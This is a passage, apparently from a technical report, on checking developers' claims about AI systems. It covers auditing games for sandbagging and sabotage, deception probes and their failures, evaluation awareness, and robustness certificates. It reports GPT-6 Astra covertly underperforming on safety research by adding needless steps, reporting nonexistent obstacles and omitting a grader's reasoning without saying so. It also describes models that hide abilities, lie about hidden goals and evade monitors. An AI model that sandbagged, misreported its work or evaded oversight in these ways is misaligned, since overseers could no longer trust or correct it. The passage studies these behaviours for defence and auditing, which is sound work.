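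The tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with ordinary chat, 8 with the autoencoder, and 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

These figures measure how well one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, used each tool. A stronger agent or an experienced person might make better use of the white-box tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the tools in general. They do support testing a method together with whoever will use it, because a probe that scores well in a laboratory may not help the examiner who has to interpret it.

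Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an earlier Anthropic agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The two agents faced different models and different faults, so the gap between 70% and 35.5% is weak evidence that the earlier agent was the better investigator.

### Models that hide their abilities

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so an agent was never wrong to suspect one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK government's AI Security Institute that also included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a particular cue. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits designed to arouse suspicion. A second team of three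 or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the examining team had 160 person-hours and could prompt and probe the models but not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. The team was confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit for release, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. Its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural. The team also estimated a 95% chance that another model, Yew, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the small model the team had been given as a trustworthy reference, padded with layers that did nothing.

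The probes had given Cedar high scores for deception on many of the tests. The examiners noticed this but did not trust the probes enough to act on it. Their caution was understandable, because the probes also reacted to double negatives in a harmless model's answers. The opposing team had taught that model to use double negatives in order to cause false alarms.

One of the examiners' controls did work well and kept them from relying on a bad reading. They told each model to underperform on purpose and checked whether the probe's score rose as the test results fell. The score did not rise for Oak, the other sandbagger, so they disregarded that probe. Later analysis confirmed that the probe could not detect when Oak was sandbagging.

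In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution restored its full performance, and the team now classified two of the five models correctly. But the same training raised one harmless model's score on a set of science questions by 10 percentage points, so a higher score after training didn't prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this training on the task where Oak underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. They conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

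The game had too few models, and only one examining team, to provide reliable error rates. Its rules may also have encouraged exaggeration, because the team could win only by giving at least a 90% chance of sandbagging to each model that was sandbagging. The game is useful mainly because it included harmless models, without which a team that suspected every model would have seemed to do very well.

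In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits identified all five correctly within two hours, with the help of an automated agent. The agent by itself would have exposed only one saboteur. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and some contained clear sabotage, but its averages and overall summaries did not show this. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

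Concealment probably explains much of the difference between the two games. The saboteurs did not try to hide, whereas Cedar had been trained to leave no visible sign. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit can catch overt sabotage. A developer that cites a successful auditing game should also specify how well the planted fault was hidden.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

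A method might also pass a test by detecting traces of the training that planted a fault, rather than the fault itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. It subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's for the first few words of unrelated web pages. These differences alone pointed to the subject of the training. When the paper used them to steer a model trained on the false baking facts, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

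An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases it also made the model learn the planted behaviour less well. A fault that arises during a developer's ordinary training, which covers a vast range of material, might leave no such traces, so a tool could do very well in an auditing game and fail on a real product.

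Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. They argue that researchers should test each tool on many kinds of planted fault, because nobody knows which kind will most resemble the faults of future models. Their results support this. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, and several white-box tools would have looked dependable if the benchmark had contained only the easiest type.

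Taylor and colleagues point out that planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Their sandbagging models had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing, where an examiner might have read it. A model that worked out such a plan for itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, but it might also resist the retraining that restored Cedar's performance.

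Planted faults are therefore more informative when a method fails than when it succeeds. If a method misses an easy planted fault, an examiner has little reason to trust it with a subtle natural one, but a method that finds the easy fault may still miss the subtle one. To test a method for the pharmacy assistant, an examiner could take 20 copies of the assistant and train ten to reassure parents falsely about cough syrup, using several training methods and plenty of unrelated text. The other ten would receive harmless training of the same kind. If the method flags eight of the faulty copies and one of the harmless ones, the examiner should report both figures alongside the result for the real assistant, because a pharmacy told only "no fault found" wouldn't know that the method missed two of the ten planted faults.

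## Verifying a claim of honesty

An honest assistant can still give a false answer, for example about a cough syrup. To tell whether the answer was a lie or a mistake, an examiner needs both the text of the reply and evidence of what the model represented as true when it replied.

### Evidence of what a model believes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false, and accepts three kinds of evidence for that belief. The conversation may contain the fact, for example if an assistant has just read in its drug database that a syrup is for adults only. The model may give the true answer once the examiner removes the pressure that led it to give the false one. Or the model may have needed to learn the fact to do well in training, as with widely known facts.

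None of this evidence is conclusive. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 paper by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model trained to say the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It may instead have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned the answer as a reflex. The paper surveys seven families of models trained to hide something and finds limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A detector that reports no lie in such a model may be right, but a test that assumes the model is lying would count that as an error.

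Asking a model about its behavior is not enough to verify that it is honest, because its answers can be wrong. When asked about four habits it did not have, such as inventing citations, Llama 3.3 without any special training confessed to each habit in 17.5% to 20% of its answers.

### Building a deception probe

A well-known recipe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who published it in 2025. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it and describe the steps. For the pharmacy assistant, they would be roughly these:

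1. The examiner writes one instruction to be honest and another to deceive, and attaches the same factual statement to both. Since the statement is identical, its wording can't explain a difference in the activations.
2. The examiner runs both versions through the assistant and records the activations at one layer for a few words of the statement.
3. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups.
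4. The examiner scores a set of ordinary replies and sets the cut-off so that 1% of them exceed it. With 1,000 replies, the cut-off lies between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.
5. The examiner tests the probe on lies and honest replies that played no part in the earlier steps.

The score of a reply with n words is the average

s = (1/n) Σ (w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the list of activations at word i. If three words score 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, the reply scores 0.7, and a cut-off of 0.6 would flag it.

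The fourth step can greatly change the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the cut-off using the scores of individual words, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. With a cut-off based on averages, detection on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

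Cooney and colleagues also built a probe that reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The training examples include lies that the model went on to deny, so the probe can't simply learn to recognise a confession.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The probes of Goyal and colleagues did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Researchers can study this with Liars' Bench, the collection used in that work, because its lies differ in subject and motive. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on a separate set of invented, exaggerated and incomplete answers, then tested them on four kinds of lie from the benchmark. The table gives AUROCs for a simple probe at a fifth and two-thirds of the depth of the model Mistral. For comparison, the last column gives AUROCs for probes trained on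 other examples of the same kind of lie, using activations recorded after a follow-up question.

| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity or character | 0.76 and 0.84 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 and 0.56 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question with a harmful purpose | 0.64 and 0.31 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
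| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 and 0.13 | 0.94 and 0.95 |

With an AUROC of 0.13, the probe rated the honest reply as more deceptive in 87% of pairs. Reversing the scores would help with this kind of lie but ruin the results for lies about identity, and an examiner with an unlabelled reply wouldn't know which rule to apply. The scores in the last column suggest that the activations do contain useful information, but they are optimistic because the training and test examples came from the same dataset. More complex probes did not consistently improve the results, and neither did sparse autoencoder features in a separate comparison on Gemma 2.

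Some of the low scores may also come from incorrect labels. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the multiple-choice set for Llama 3.3, the checking model's answers conflicted with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every dataset. This is encouraging if the examiner can list the relevant kinds of lie in advance.

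von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what probes learn instead of truth. They had models answer factual questions either as an ordinary assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther, and counted any contradiction of the ordinary assistant's consistent answer as a lie. The rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.86 on Llama 3.3. But only the false answers came with an instruction to play a role, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues placed the true answers after the same instruction, the score fell to 0.44. The follow-up probe of Cooney and colleagues fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

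Another test compared a correct answer that broke a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that followed it. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The remaining probe did well on this test but got every pair the wrong way round in another. An assistant that misleads parents because the shop told it to promote a syrup is also following instructions, so a probe with this flaw could rate its lies as honest.

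Better training examples can correct much of this. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions on which the instructions ordered the model to answer wrongly, and labelled each answer by its truth. Their new probe scored 0.98 on the role-playing answers, even when true and false answers had the same instruction. It also scored perfectly on the tests for obedience and two other misleading cues, but they had designed its training data to remove exactly those cues, and others probably remain. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the role-playing answers.

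### The dispute over labels

Every score so far depends on researchers knowing which replies are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often don't know. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and they see three obstacles to labelling it.

A model may give a false answer because it has learned to respond to a cue. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be reacting to the name, without representing what Alice will believe.

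Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility, and the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This would count as a lie under MASK, though the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real users.

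Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found that getting it to drop that identity was very hard. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its false answers may have been sincere.

This last problem affects the honesty claim for the pharmacy assistant, which rests on comparing its answers with and without the shop's instruction to promote a product. If the instruction states that the syrup suits small children, the assistant may believe it. An examiner should therefore check whether the instruction contains false information or only an incentive to mislead.

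Researchers have responded to Smith and colleagues by looking for more reliable labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for statements that a model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues agree that examples of these are easier to produce, but note that researchers must still establish what the model believes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored models to avoid having to plant lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 of that paper's politically sensitive questions, on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. The same model sometimes answers such a question truthfully, which is some evidence that it knows the truth.

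Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and kept only the lies where a model's written reasoning revealed what it believed. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, but denied knowing the user's gender in its reply. When asked to translate a sentence into French, the same model used feminine endings for the speaker, which is better evidence of its belief than the denial alone. The models that hid the user's gender applied their belief to new tasks like this in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model.

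The detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
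| Word probabilities after unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, and its near-chance accuracy was partly due to the cut-off. A judge model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because every lie in the test came with reasoning that revealed it.

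This advantage reflects a circularity that Smith and colleagues also describe. To prove that a test case is a lie, researchers must detect the lie by some other method, so the test excludes lies that no method can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, although they may still help in a wider audit. The objection is weaker for many claims about the pharmacy assistant. If the assistant has been given the drug's database entry and contradicts it, the examiner has good grounds to label the reply a knowing falsehood without settling whether the assistant meant to deceive.

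### What newer probes add to the outputs

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve detection with more data and larger probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, most of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The conversation or common knowledge shows which answers are false, so the same labels apply to any competent model. Their largest probe reads six layers and every word of the last exchange.

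When monitoring AI agents for sabotage, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, only slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read the agents' actions. Activations should matter more where the text contains no evidence. To test this, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Two of these models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying, so the wording doesn't reveal which one it is. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model trained to fail maths questions. On the political falsehoods, their AUROCs were at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

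Even here, white-box access had little advantage over grey-box access. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the models whether they had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the large probe. An examiner with access to word probabilities but no activations could have done about as well. In AuditBench, white-box tools rarely helped the auditing agent, which is another reason not to assume that deeper access will reveal more.

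The result can also depend on whom the model is talking to. One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When the instructions identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free customers. An examiner who tested it only as a free customer would have missed the steering, so the pharmacy assistant's examiner should use the shop's real instructions.

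### Whether text alone can establish honesty

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that nobody can reliably verify honesty from text alone. In their definition, an honest model gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε if a question has one, and otherwise declines to answer with at least that probability. Their example is a question about the conclusions of a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. In one possible world the study exists, and in another it doesn't. If the model's reply depends only on the question, honesty in both worlds requires

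(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) ≤ 1

because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This is impossible if ε is below 0.5.

A second theorem concerns a supervisor who rewards replies but lacks the resources to check plausible ones. The supervisor sees the same text whether the reply is true or invented, so gives the same reward. Training on these rewards cannot teach the model to answer when its reply would be true and decline when it would be invented. Adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

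Both theorems follow from their assumptions, but the assumptions often fail. A model's replies depend on its training data as well as the question, and that data would probably differ between a world with the study and one without. A model whose replies ignored the state of the world would also fail even if everyone could inspect its internals, so the first theorem is not really about what a supervisor can see. The second theorem does not apply to answers that an examiner has the resources to check, and comparing a random sample of the assistant's replies with medicine leaflets takes little effort. Mason and Anand restrict the result to supervising a system in use, with a limited budget for each query.

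The definition of dishonesty here also differs from the one used for lies. A model that gives an outdated dose it believes is correct would be dishonest under this definition.

Their experiments give some support for access beyond text. They asked four small models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Entropy separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.757, while no feature of the text exceeded 0.70. The models' stated confidence scored only 0.28 to 0.36 because it was higher when they invented answers. But reversing that ranking would give 0.64 to 0.72, so the text did contain evidence. Entropy was also lower, rather than higher, for invented citations, which the models produced fluently. Since entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, it could easily miss a confident lie.

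The identical denials in the experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues show only that a single transcript may not reveal whether a model is lying. Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure can expose some lies using text alone, but not lies the model tells in both cases.

### How many flags are lies

Suppose the pharmacy assistant sends 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. A probe catches 90% of the lies and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 lies, but also 999 of the 99,900 honest replies, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are lies. In general, the share of flags that are lies is

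πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of replies that are lies, t the share of lies caught and f the false positive rate. If the examiner could reduce f to 0.1% and still catch 90% of the lies, the share would rise to 47%. In practice, a stricter cut-off usually misses more lies.

The probe is still useful for deciding what to read. An examiner would need to read about 1,000 random replies to find one lie, but only about 12 flagged ones. A single flag is weak evidence against the firm, though, so someone must check the flagged reply against the drug database or the assistant's answers to neutral questions.

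Estimating the total number of lies from the flags is harder. If the rates are exactly right, the examiner can subtract the 1,000 flags expected from 100,000 honest replies and divide the remaining 89 by t − f, or 0.89, to get 100 lies. But if the true false positive rate is 1.1%, the probe will produce about 1,189 flags and the same calculation will give 212 lies, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point would more than double the estimate.

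The examiner therefore needs to measure the false positive rate on many honest replies about medicines, because Cooney and colleagues set their cut-offs on replies to general requests, and a probe may score warnings about overdoses differently. If the firm claims that a named probe flags no more than a stated share of answers, that share must exceed the false positive rate, or even an honest assistant would fail.

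### Models that recognise a test

These rates apply to the product only if the assistant behaves in the test as it does with customers. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, puts this in doubt. In 2025, the outside evaluator Apollo Research measured how often two OpenAI models explicitly reasoned about being in an evaluation. After training intended to reduce covert misbehaviour, the rate rose from 0.9% to 5.5% of samples for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. The models also misbehaved less, but Apollo cautioned that greater awareness of the tests could explain part of the improvement.

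The problem has grown since. According to the newsletter Transformer, evaluations came up in the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, much more often than in that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning, so the true rate may be higher still. Apollo concluded that this limited what its tests of Astra could show. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for the next version. The card reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, greater success at evading monitors that read the model's reasoning.

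A model can recognise a test without saying so in its output, so an examiner may want to look at the activations. One approach is to train a probe to distinguish test prompts from real customers' questions, remove the probe's direction from the activations, and repeat the honesty test. Suppose the assistant contradicts its settled answers in 5 of 1,000 conversations before the change and 40 after it, while random changes of the same size leave the figure near 5. In that case, the original test probably understated the problem. The examiner would still have to rule out that the direction represents something other than test recognition, such as the tidy wording of test prompts.

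Making tests look like ordinary use is simpler. The painkiller test already does this by drawing questions from the shop's chat logs. Evaluation awareness could also distort tests of the lie detector. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model might tell obvious lies while researchers evaluate a detector and save subtler ones for later. They know of no study that has tested this.

### Comparing matched tasks

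An examiner can sometimes find concealed behaviour without knowing what the model believes. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on AI safety research than on comparable tasks, without telling users. OpenAI's researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that in most of these sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

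The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, describes how OpenAI tested whether Astra performs differently on work that looks like safety research. OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. It then used a hidden checklist to measure how much of each task the model completed. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two versions.

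OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what might explain the gap:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to conceal reduced help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even brief ethical doubts | 0.75 |

Refusals and stated plans to conceal therefore account for little of the gap. The last row links the gap to ethical doubts but does not prove that the doubts caused it, since the runs without them may have differed in other ways. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or deliberately obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not identify the exact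 cause.

Searching Astra's reasoning for explicit decisions to reduce its help without telling the user would have made the problem look small. In staff use, such decisions appeared in only 0.25% of safety-related tasks, compared with 0.11% of ordinary capabilities research. A lie detector might also have missed some cases. When a researcher asked for an export that included a grading model's reasoning, Astra left that reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues target false statements, so a true but incomplete summary would be outside their scope.

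An examiner could ask the pharmacy assistant the same parents' questions about two syrups that have identical ingredients and differ only in brand, one being the shop's own. If the assistant leaves out the age warning more often for the shop's brand, the brand is affecting its advice, whatever the assistant believes. This method finds only differences that someone thinks to test. For example, OpenAI built its matched tasks after staff had complained, including one researcher whose project made no progress for days until they switched to another model.

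## Verifying a claim of robustness

A claim of robustness covers inputs that nobody has thought to test. The table lists four kinds of evidence for such a claim, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What a good result supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | No input in a defined set changes the output, or accuracy is at least a stated figure | The set may be tiny, or the figure only an average |
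| Random testing | Failures are rarer than a stated rate, with stated confidence | The result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way |
| Adversarial testing | Attackers with stated skill, access and time found no failure | Better attackers might find one |
| Process audit | The developer tests the system properly and acts on the results | Good procedures can still miss a serious weakness |

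Stronger evidence usually covers less. A proof may apply only to slight changes to one photograph, while an audit can cover the whole product.

### Certificates for small changes

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change under a defined set of input changes. Exact methods determine whether any change in the set would alter the output. Conservative methods are faster, but they sometimes fail to certify a safe input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that neither approach had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard test of image classifiers.

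Tools that analyse a network directly now compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest in which each tool receives a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

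Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be marked correct. The 2026 rules allow no margin on the input. A counterexample whose output misses the required range by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organisers no longer use it to penalise a tool that proved the property. Results very close to the boundary can also depend on the software that runs the network.

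Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Suppose the pharmacy also has a classifier that identifies pills from photographs. The firm makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, that answer stays the same under any change to the photograph smaller than

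R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

The formula works because changing the photograph by a distance d also moves its noisy copies by d. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, this lowers the probability of the top answer to

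Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The answer keeps its majority while this figure is above one half, which is true whenever d is less than R.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of size 0.5 would leave the top answer with a probability of at least 91%. An attacker could alter 100 colour values by 29 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 9 steps each, without changing the answer. The guarantee covers every change smaller than R, including those from attacks not yet invented.

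It does not cover some changes that people would barely notice. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Brightening each by one step out of 255 changes the image by 1.52, which is outside the radius. Rotating the pill or photographing it again would usually change the image far more.

The certificate also doesn't establish that the answer is right. If the classifier mistakes one painkiller for another, the certificate guarantees that it will keep making the same mistake when someone alters the photograph slightly. Standard certificates apply to one input at a time (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026), so a new photograph needs a new certificate. The guarantee covers only the version of the classifier that takes a vote among noisy copies of the photograph, so it doesn't apply if a firm certifies that version but sells the ordinary classifier.

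Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the examiner estimates a lower bound from the noisy runs. If all n runs agree, the bound with 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which reaches 0.99 after about 690 unanimous runs. With σ = 0.5, 10,000 unanimous runs would give a radius of 1.60, and 100,000 would raise it only to 1.91. The theorem is exact, but each certificate has a small chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

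*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certifying one input typically takes tens of thousands of runs, and it presents a method that reduces the computation by nearly a factor of ten. Noise also reduces accuracy. One ImageNet classifier from Cohen and colleagues was correct on 67% of ordinary images and certifiably correct within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. For a radius of 3.0, which needed more noise, the figures were 44% and 12%.

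### Certificates for language models

Smoothing is harder to apply to text, because adding a small number to a word doesn't produce a slightly different word. Researchers instead hide or replace parts of the text at random. According to *CluCERT* (2025), smoothing has had limited use in text so far and takes a lot of compute because each certificate requires many runs of a large model.

Some of these certificates also depend on doubtful assumptions. SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that this rarely holds. It instead allows a small probability ε that the attack still succeeds, and calculates the guarantee from data on how often real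 attacks succeed. This is more realistic, but the guarantee's reliability depends on how closely the measured attacks resemble the ones a product will face.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that hides random parts of the prompt and declines to answer if the leading result is not clearly ahead of the alternative. A defence that always declined would never make a mistake, so the paper counts an input as a success only if the model is correct and the certificate holds. Examiners should ask for the same figure.

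Such methods can protect against limited edits to a message. But a customer who pretends to be a doctor may write an entirely different message, so no limit on the number of changed words would cover that attack.

Researchers have applied direct verification to parts of small language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used it to check how closely sparse autoencoders and similar tools match the layers they are meant to explain. Their main results are for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They built a set of inputs that included synonyms for each word, then proved an upper limit on the tool's error across the set. They checked layers separately because the verifiers could not handle the full model.

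These results combine into a proof about the whole model only if every possible output of one block of layers lies within the set of inputs already checked for the next block. In one GPT-2 example, the checked set was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff expect better verifiers and retrained models to close the gap.

These results also matter to examiners who use features as an alarm. When another model rephrased a sentence, the 20 most active features often changed. In the worst cases found, the overlap in an average layer fell to between 0.13 and 0.54 across the models and tools tested, where 1 means identical features. Part of this change comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction after 21% of single-synonym replacements. Retraining one autoencoder lowered the proven upper limit on its error by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20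 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. An examiner whose alarm depends on an "overdose" feature should test the alarm on rephrased questions.

As of 2026, certificates for language models cover either limited edits under stated assumptions or single layers of small models, which is far from enough to prove the painkiller claim.

### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

Smoothing does not use any knowledge of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such knowledge to shorten a proof. They trained 151 tiny one-layer language models to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

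There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to try them all. That works here but would be infeasible for a model whose inputs are whole sentences, so Gross and colleagues worked out what the models had learned. Each model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the number that receives the most attention.

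This structure reduces the number of cases to check. For the input 10, 25, 50, 30, for example, Gross and colleagues proved that a model of this type will answer correctly if it answers correctly on certain simpler inputs, which end in 30, include 50 and use only one of 10 and 25. There are far fewer of these simpler inputs because each contains at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on a number's size and assume the worst case for everything this description leaves out.

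| Proof | Approximate calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern, with worst-case limits on the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for tightening those limits | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row, and only the accuracy that the proof guarantees changes. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues obtained better guarantees when their explanation matched the model more closely. The guarantee can therefore be used to test an explanation, although a low guarantee may also result from a clumsy proof.

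These proofs cover every possible input, unlike a smoothing certificate, but they guarantee only average accuracy. A model with a guarantee of 95.3% could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker could choose one of those inputs every time.

The main obstacle to larger models is that small errors accumulate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out how this happens from one layer to the next. In simplified notation, the worst-case error E after layer l satisfies

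E_l ≤ K · E_{l−1} + e

where K is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error and e is the new error it adds. If K is 2 and e is 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, over 1,000 times the error from a single layer. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't assume this unless someone explains why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

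Later work has improved parts of the method without solving this problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to judge explanations found by other means. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports that a follow-up study on another mathematical task used a more detailed explanation to prove a better guarantee with a proof of the same length. It also identifies a second bottleneck, the need to write a new proof by hand for each model and task.

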